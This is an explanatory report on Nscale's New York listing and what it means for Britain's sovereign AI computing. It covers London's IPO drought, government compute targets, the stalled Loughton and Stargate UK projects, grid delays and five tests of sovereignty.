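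The fund manager Clive Beagles goes further and says that at the current rate of takeovers there will be no UK stock market left in ten years. Lyon reports that companies worth £132 billion had received unsolicited bids by the beginning of September 2026. At that rate, about £200 billion a year, bidders would buy the whole £2.4 trillion FTSE 100 in twelve years. That is close to Beagles's estimate, but it assumes that every bid succeeds, share prices never rise and no companies join the market. Peel Hunt puts this year's bids at only £74 billion by mid-October, and at that rate it would take about 25 years. Takeovers also come in waves, and at the 2025 rate of £35 billion it would take nearly 70 years.

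The opposing view is that large companies choose an exchange as they would a supplier, and that London gets a reasonable share of listings. Wright and colleagues found that the 130 European companies that moved to America in ten years were only 2% of those listed in Europe. Nearly 90% of European IPOs took place on the company's home market. Most of the companies that left had ordinary business reasons, such as large American sales. London attracts foreign companies in the same way, and few people in Britain would call Airtel Money's choice of London a national loss for Dubai.

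This is a convincing account of Nscale, Wise and Ferguson, but Britain is doing worse than the European averages suggest. British companies made up 51 of the 130 companies that left, or 39%, and 40% of the value. If 130 companies are 2% of Europe's total, that total is about 6,500, and London has roughly a quarter of them. British companies have therefore been leaving about twice as often as other European companies. Britain shares a language with the United States and has a similar legal system, which makes moving easier, and many British companies have large American businesses.

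The shortage of new listings is better evidence of decline. A healthy market loses companies to takeovers every year and replaces them with younger ones, but London has had 11 sizeable IPOs since the start of 2023, compared with 166 takeover bids. If Nscale had listed in London, it would have added only one more IPO, though its choice would have mattered more if Quantexa or Revolut had then followed.

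## What does the choice say about Britain's plans for its own AI computing?

Britain's plans for its own AI computing depend far more on electricity and customers than on where Nscale lists its shares. When Nscale filed in September 2026, it had no running data centre in Britain. A month later the press reported that it had lost Microsoft as the customer for its largest British project, at Loughton in Essex. The grid there can't supply the power until the 2030s.

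### What the government wants

In January 2025 Keir Starmer's government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and accepted nearly all of them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is in charge of carrying them out. In its *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025), DSIT promised to expand Britain's "sovereign compute capacity" at least twentyfold by 2030.

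The detailed table in the same document limits that promise to the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers for researchers and small companies, rather than the whole country. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) set the target at 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, up from 21 in 2025. An exaFLOP is a quintillion calculations a second. The government has committed up to £2 billion to public computing, more than half of it for this expansion.

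Privately owned data centres count towards a separate target. The government wants Britain to have at least 6 gigawatts of data centres suitable for AI by 2030, about three times the 2025 capacity, according to RCR Wireless' *UK sets 6 GW target for AI-capable DC capacity by 2030*. Nscale's British projects would count towards the 6 gigawatts but not the 420 exaFLOPS.

Loughton's 23,040 Nvidia chips would have had a combined peak speed of roughly 230 exaFLOPS, more than half of what the government wants from all its public AI computers in 2030. But the site's first 50 megawatts would have been less than 1% of the 6-gigawatt target.

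| Aim | Target | Latest published position |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI computers | 420 exaFLOPS by 2030 | 21 exaFLOPS in 2025, up from 2 in 2024 |
| AI data centres of all kinds | 6 gigawatts by 2030 | About 2 gigawatts in July 2025 |
| AI Growth Zones | 500 megawatts or more in each | Five zones by January 2026 |
| Sovereign AI Unit | Support for British AI companies | Up to £500 million |

AI Growth Zones are areas where the government promises data centre developers better access to power and help with planning permission. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) infographic lists zones in Oxfordshire, South Wales, North Wales, the North East and Lanarkshire, and puts the investment pledged since January 2025 at £68 billion. Loughton is not in any of these zones. The £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit comes from the government's first-year review of the *AI Opportunities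 Action Plan*, published at the same time as the infographic.

In July 2025 the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* concluded that Britain was unlikely to reach its 6-gigawatt target at the pace it was then building. Britain may also need more than that. The UK government's *Compute Evidence Annex* cites a McKinsey projection that British demand for AI computing could rise from 1.8 gigawatts in 2024 to as much as 13.6 gigawatts by 2035.

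In *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, from November 2025, the UK government expects allies such as the United States and the European Union to host some of Britain's AI computing, while Britain keeps the ability to act independently "where it matters most". TechRadar's *The AI opportunity action plan* notes that, under the Action Plan, sovereign compute was expected to be the smallest part of Britain's total.

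The Action Plan also called for "companies at the frontier that will be our UK national champions". DSIT promised such companies computing power in the growth zones, public data sets, help bringing talented staff to Britain and introductions to the national security services. None of this help depends on where a company lists. "At the frontier" is a better description of a company that develops AI models than of one that rents out chips, but ministers were soon presenting Nscale as a British success.

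### How Nscale came to stand for the plan

On 13 January 2025, the day the Action Plan came out, the government called Nscale "one of the UK's leading AI companies" in a press release. It said Nscale would invest $2.5 billion in British data centres over three years and had signed a contract to build the country's largest sovereign AI data centre at Loughton by 2026. Nscale was less than eight months old. Computer Weekly points out that the company had not yet had to file accounts, so it is unclear what the government based its description on.

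Nscale's status rose further on 16 September 2025, just before Donald Trump's state visit to Britain. Microsoft announced that it would invest $30 billion in the country by 2028, including in Britain's largest supercomputer, planned for Loughton in partnership with Nscale. On the same day, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) announced a project with Nscale and Nvidia to run OpenAI's models on computers in Britain, "particularly for specialist use cases where jurisdiction matters". Government press releases about both deals called Nscale a British firm.

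Most of Nscale's business with Microsoft was already abroad. *Nscale inks massive AI infrastructure deal with Microsoft* lists the chips planned that October as 104,000 in Texas, 52,000 in Norway, 12,600 in Portugal and 23,000, or 12% of the total, at Loughton in Britain.

Nscale's third British project is smaller and more clearly meant for British users. On 23 April 2026, Nscale and BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, announced plans for up to 14 megawatts of AI data centres at three existing BT sites (Nscale, 2026). BT would provide the buildings' connections and sell the computing to businesses and public bodies, which could use it "under UK control". Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the investment would help Britain grow "our own capability at home".

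### What went wrong at Loughton

Nscale pledged £2 billion for a data centre in Loughton, a commuter town on the north-eastern edge of London. The site would have 50 megawatts at first and 90 later, and Nscale expected it to provide 250 permanent jobs. Microsoft would rent the chips.

The opening date kept changing. The government first gave it as 2026, and Nscale later planned to install the chips by the first quarter of 2027, according to Wheatley. In March 2026 Nscale was still aiming for the last quarter of that year. But when the *Guardian* investigated the site, it found a scaffolding yard and no evidence of construction (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*).

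By July Nscale had planning permission but knew that its 90-megawatt grid connection would arrive too late for an opening in 2027. The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay* reports that Nscale had talked to Bloom Energy, a Californian company whose fuel cells can generate electricity on site from natural gas.

The delay then grew from months to years. On 18 October, *The Telegraph* reported that Nscale would not get its electricity connection until the 2030s and that Microsoft had pulled out. The electricity had been due by the end of 2026 (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*).

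Nscale replied that it remained "committed to both the Loughton project and the UK". It was looking for other sources of power for Loughton and for other British sites, and blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" that did not affect its other contracts with Microsoft. Nscale's November filing, which showed a slight rise in total contracted revenue, is consistent with that.

Microsoft declined to comment, and *The Telegraph* did not report why the company left (Dina, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*, 2026). The lack of power would be reason enough, since a customer that wants chips in 2027 can't use a building that won't get electricity until the 2030s. But Microsoft had also turned down capacity from Nscale in Texas and West Virginia, so it may already have wanted to leave.

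### What became of Stargate UK

OpenAI's commitment to Stargate UK was weak from the start. The company said it would "explore" renting up to 8,000 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026 and might later increase this to 31,000. The project was to use several sites, including Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside that the government had just included in its North East growth zone.

OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026, nine days after that first quarter ended. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) reports that the regulation was mainly Britain's copyright rules for AI. OpenAI was also cutting its spending plans before its own stock market listing, so it would have had reason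 to review a British project whatever the price of electricity.

In July the *Guardian* reported that OpenAI appeared never to have visited Cobalt Park. 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the investigation, says official records showed no meetings between the local authorities and either OpenAI or Nscale. People familiar with the planning told the *Guardian* that the government had hurriedly asked the two companies to agree a deal before Trump's visit because it needed a big announcement. Nscale replied that its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside, but did not say whether the officer had met local officials. OpenAI repeated its April statement.

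The government had advertised £30 billion of potential investment in the North East zone. A separate data centre by Blackstone accounted for £10 billion of this, according to AInauten's *OpenAI's apparent failure to visit key site raises questions over UK investment* (2026). DSIT had estimated the other £20 billion by working out how much someone would have to spend to use all the electricity planned for the site. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption obtained that explanation through a freedom of information request, according to EuropeanPowell's *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026). EuropeanPowell, a Substack writer who advised the group, adds that ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the government created the zone.

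The government answered that a taskforce was working on the zone and that it planned 1.1 gigawatts of capacity there. Stargate UK could have used only a small part of that. Loughton's plans allowed about 2.2 kilowatts per chip, and at that rate OpenAI's 31,000 GPUs would need 67 megawatts, or 6% of the planned capacity. The first 8,000 would need about 17 megawatts.

| British project | What Nscale and its partners planned | Position in late 2026 |
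|---|---|---|
| Loughton | 50 megawatts, rising to 90, with 23,040 GPUs from late 2026 or early 2027 | No grid power until the 2030s; Microsoft has left |
| Stargate UK | Up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, perhaps 31,000 later | OpenAI paused it in April |
| BT sites | Up to 14 megawatts at three sites | Announced in April without an opening date |

The BT project is the most promising of the three, though it is the smallest. The sites already exist, and 14 megawatts split between three sites should be much easier to connect than 90 in one place. Together they could hold about 6,500 GPUs like those planned for Loughton. Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's most powerful public AI computer, has about 5,400 older GPUs.

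Nscale has also been late abroad, notably at Glomfjord in Norway, although that site is at least partly running. Britain is therefore not the cause of all its delays.

### Five tests of sovereign compute

"Sovereign" AI computing can mean at least five things. Nscale fits some of these meanings well and others badly, and a New York listing affects only two of them.

| Test | Nscale's position | Effect of listing in New York instead of London |
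|---|---|---|
| Location: are the computers in Britain? | None were running there in September 2026 | None directly |
| Ownership: do British investors own the company? | The largest known shareholder is Norwegian, and most other named investors are American | Probably slightly more American ownership |
| Operation: who runs the computers? | Nscale, with 400 to 500 jobs in Britain | None directly |
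| Legal jurisdiction: which country's courts and officials have power over the company? | English parent; American sites already under American law | More American regulation |
| Guaranteed access: can Britain use the computers when they are scarce? | American customers have reserved most of the capacity | None |

**Location** matters most if a country fears that others might cut off its access to computing, or if the law requires sensitive data to stay in the country. It is also the easiest requirement to meet without gaining much control. The Loughton data centre would have been in Britain, but Microsoft would have decided who used the chips.

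A London listing would have done little to increase British ownership of Nscale. Funds that track the FTSE 100 might have bought about 1% of the company at first, while American funds would probably have bought many of the other shares on sale. BT is listed in London and ministers trust it with sovereign computing, yet its largest shareholder is Bharti, an Indian group that bought nearly a quarter of BT in 2024.

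The government can also protect its interests in a company that doesn't have British owners. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 allows ministers to block a takeover of a British company on security grounds, wherever its shares trade. At BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, the state holds a "special share" that lets it veto certain changes, including a foreign takeover. Similar arrangements are possible at Nscale because its parent company is English. Moving the parent to Delaware would weaken British control more than listing in New York would.

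Nscale has a fair claim to be British in its **operation** because it runs its own systems and has a large London office. But some of its expertise is abroad, including at its Norwegian sites and at Anyscale in San Francisco.

The best argument that the listing damages sovereignty is about legal jurisdiction. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from a company subject to American jurisdiction even if it stores the data abroad. A New York listing gives Nscale one more tie to the United States and puts it under SEC supervision. But the company already has staff, building projects and lenders there, so American courts could probably claim jurisdiction over it anyway.

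Nscale's customers often pose a bigger legal risk than Nscale does. If Microsoft rents a whole data centre, it holds the users' data, and Nscale may not be able to read any of it. In June 2025 a senior Microsoft lawyer told the French Senate he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without France's consent. The same problem would have arisen at Loughton whichever exchange Nscale chose.

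European customers may use a stricter test. The European Union increasingly wants EU residents to control important cloud services, according to CITP's *Mapping the UK's data centres build out*, and the strictest versions of its proposals would hold back Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Nscale markets itself in Europe as an alternative to American companies, but Britain is outside the EU too. If the rules required control from within the EU, a London listing would not help Nscale meet them.

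Nscale does worst on **guaranteed access**. Microsoft and Anthropic, its two main customers, would have first claim on the chips they have reserved. OpenAI did not mention any capacity set aside for the British government when it announced Stargate UK, and neither did Nscale when it announced the BT sites. In an emergency, ministers would have to ask Nscale's customers to give up computing they had paid for.

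Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer, passes all five tests because the University of Bristol runs it in Britain and DSIT allocates time on it, though its chips come from Nvidia.

### What holds Britain back more than the listing?

Electricity connections are the most serious obstacle. Ingham reports that projects with contracts to draw power from the grid totalled 125 gigawatts in June 2025, up from 41 in November 2024, and that data centres made up at least 80 gigawatts of that. The total is more than twice what Britain normally uses on a winter evening. Many of these projects will never go ahead, but they hold places in the queue that others could use.

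In July 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, proposed charging large data centre projects a deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, refundable once they were connected. For a 90-megawatt site like Loughton, that would be £21 million to £64 million. A company with a £2 billion project and a real customer could afford the deposit and would benefit from a shorter queue. But if the wires around London can't carry more power, as Nscale's reply suggests, someone will also have to build new ones.

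Nscale is avoiding this problem at Monarch in West Virginia by producing its own electricity from gas. According to a company announcement carried by the Australian news agency AAP, the campus will operate independently of the local grid. Nscale could try the same at Loughton with fuel cells, but gas costs much more in Britain, and the site, on the edge of London, has less room for a power plant.

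High electricity prices matter too, but less than having no electricity. British industry paid about four times as much for power as American industry in 2023. Suppose a 90-megawatt data centre pays £100 more per megawatt-hour in Britain than it would elsewhere. Running at full power all year, it would use:

90 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 788,400 megawatt-hours

The extra cost would be about £79 million a year. A year's delay would cost more, at £400 million, if £2 billion of buildings and equipment lost a fifth of its value each year. The price difference is still large enough to send a customer who has a choice to Norway. In November 2025 the government promised discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in some growth zones, which would remove about a quarter of that hypothetical gap.

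Britain also has to import the chips. Chips account for about two-thirds of Monarch's planned cost. If Loughton's budget had the same proportions, about £1.3 billion of the £2 billion investment in Britain would have gone on imported chips. Briefly's *Missing money, shipped chips and a 350,000% profit*, a summary of *Guardian* reporting, says that Nscale and CoreWeave both expected to spend much of their promised British investment on Nvidia chips, which they would then rent to users including American technology companies. The government told the *Guardian* that the companies had supplied the investment figures and that it had no way of auditing them.

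Relying on American customers is a separate weakness. Loughton and Stargate UK each depended on one American company, and each stalled when that company changed its plans. Microsoft replaced OpenAI at Nscale's project in Norway, but Nscale can't offer a replacement customer any power at Loughton. Nscale could look for more customers in Britain, but the BT project suggests the company expects British demand for sovereign computing to be fairly small at first.

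Public money is limited as well. At Monarch's cost of about $53 million per megawatt, the Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million would pay for only 13 megawatts of data centre, and the £2 billion for public computing would pay for about 50 megawatts. The government can't build a company of Nscale's size with these budgets, even if it spends all the money on a single company.

It can help to raise private money, though. In August 2026 the state-owned National Wealth Fund guaranteed £202 million for DataVita, a Scottish company that is expanding one data centre in the Lanarkshire growth zone and building another. The guarantee helped DataVita, which has not sold shares on any stock exchange, to borrow £300 million from lenders including ING, ABN AMRO and Santander, according to the Cabinet Office's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026). DataVita's managing director said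 that work was well advanced and that customers had contracted for every megawatt.

But Lanarkshire also involves an American company, CoreWeave, which announced in 2025 that it would install its chips in DataVita's buildings there. British ownership of a building doesn't necessarily mean British control of the computing inside it.

### Can Britain export computing that it doesn't host?

Nscale answers critics of its foreign sites by saying that Britain can export its skills. The source close to the company told Koopman, "We're a London company, but we also want to be a global company". The idea is reasonable, since British engineering firms have long designed bridges and airports for other countries, and their fees count as British exports.

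The export would be small compared with Nscale's revenue. Suppose Nscale's foreign subsidiaries pay the British company for the work of 500 people, at £150,000 each plus a 10% profit margin, or £82.5 million a year. Nscale's contracts, once fully running, would produce about $18 billion (£13.4 billion) a year, so the British work would be worth 0.6% of the revenue. Most of the rest would pay for chips, electricity, local staff and interest. Britain would normally tax the profit earned in Britain, and the United States would tax the profit earned in West Virginia.

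Nscale could export more than this if it developed valuable software or designs in Britain and charged its foreign sites to use them, much as Arm charges for its chip designs. Nscale has not shown that its technology is comparable to Arm's. It buys its most important component from Nvidia, and so do its competitors.

A working British data centre to show customers would also make British expertise easier to sell. Nscale's engineers have instead gained their experience at sites such as Narvik and Glomfjord, as have Norwegian companies and workers.

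Still, the office jobs are worth having. Nscale's existing British workforce is up to twice as large as the permanent staff it planned for Loughton, and the office doesn't need a 90-megawatt connection. If Britain wanted only well-paid jobs, it might do better with the head office than with the data centre. But it would then have little claim to sovereign compute, because the computers would be in other countries.

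### A British champion or an American dependency?

Supporters of Nscale can argue that foreign money is the only realistic way to build a British company of this kind, and that one that refused American capital would have stayed small. No British fund has led any of Nscale's large funding rounds, and the state's entire budget for backing AI companies is less than a quarter of what Nscale hoped to raise in its IPO.

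The size of Nscale's British competitors supports this. NexGen Cloud, a London company that rents out GPUs under the name Hyperstack, raised $45 million in April 2025. Nscale has raised about 70 times as much from private share sales. NexGen may be a better business, since Nscale makes enormous losses, but NexGen could not take on a contract like Anthropic's.

A company can have foreign investors and still be a national asset, as the Dutch company ASML is. ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Its shares trade in New York as well as Amsterdam, and American funds own many of them, but its factories and engineers are mostly in the Netherlands, and other countries can't easily replace what it makes.

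The opposing argument is that Nscale has none of ASML's bargaining power. Americans provide most of its contracts, much of its money and all of its most important chips. If they disagreed with the British government about who should use those chips, Nscale would find it very hard to side with Britain. Even in ASML's case, the United States persuaded the Dutch government to restrict sales to China, and much of Washington's leverage came from the American parts in ASML's machines. Nscale depends on American technology far more than ASML does.

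Both arguments are partly right, because they concern different aims. Foreign capital has helped create a large company with hundreds of jobs in London, which is one reasonable meaning of "champion". It has not given Britain computers it can count on, and a London listing would not have either. The critics are right about sovereignty, but Nscale's customer contracts and its dependence on Nvidia are much better evidence for their case than the New York listing.

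The government could buy the missing control through a contract. Anthropic is to pay Nscale about $16 million a year for each megawatt at Monarch. At that price, reserving 5 megawatts at a British site, enough for about 2,300 chips, would cost around £60 million a year. DSIT's roadmap already allows for renting cloud computing alongside the public supercomputers, so ministers would not need a new policy, though they would still need a site with electricity. The contract could give them priority in an emergency, which they could enforce in an English court wherever the supplier's shares traded.
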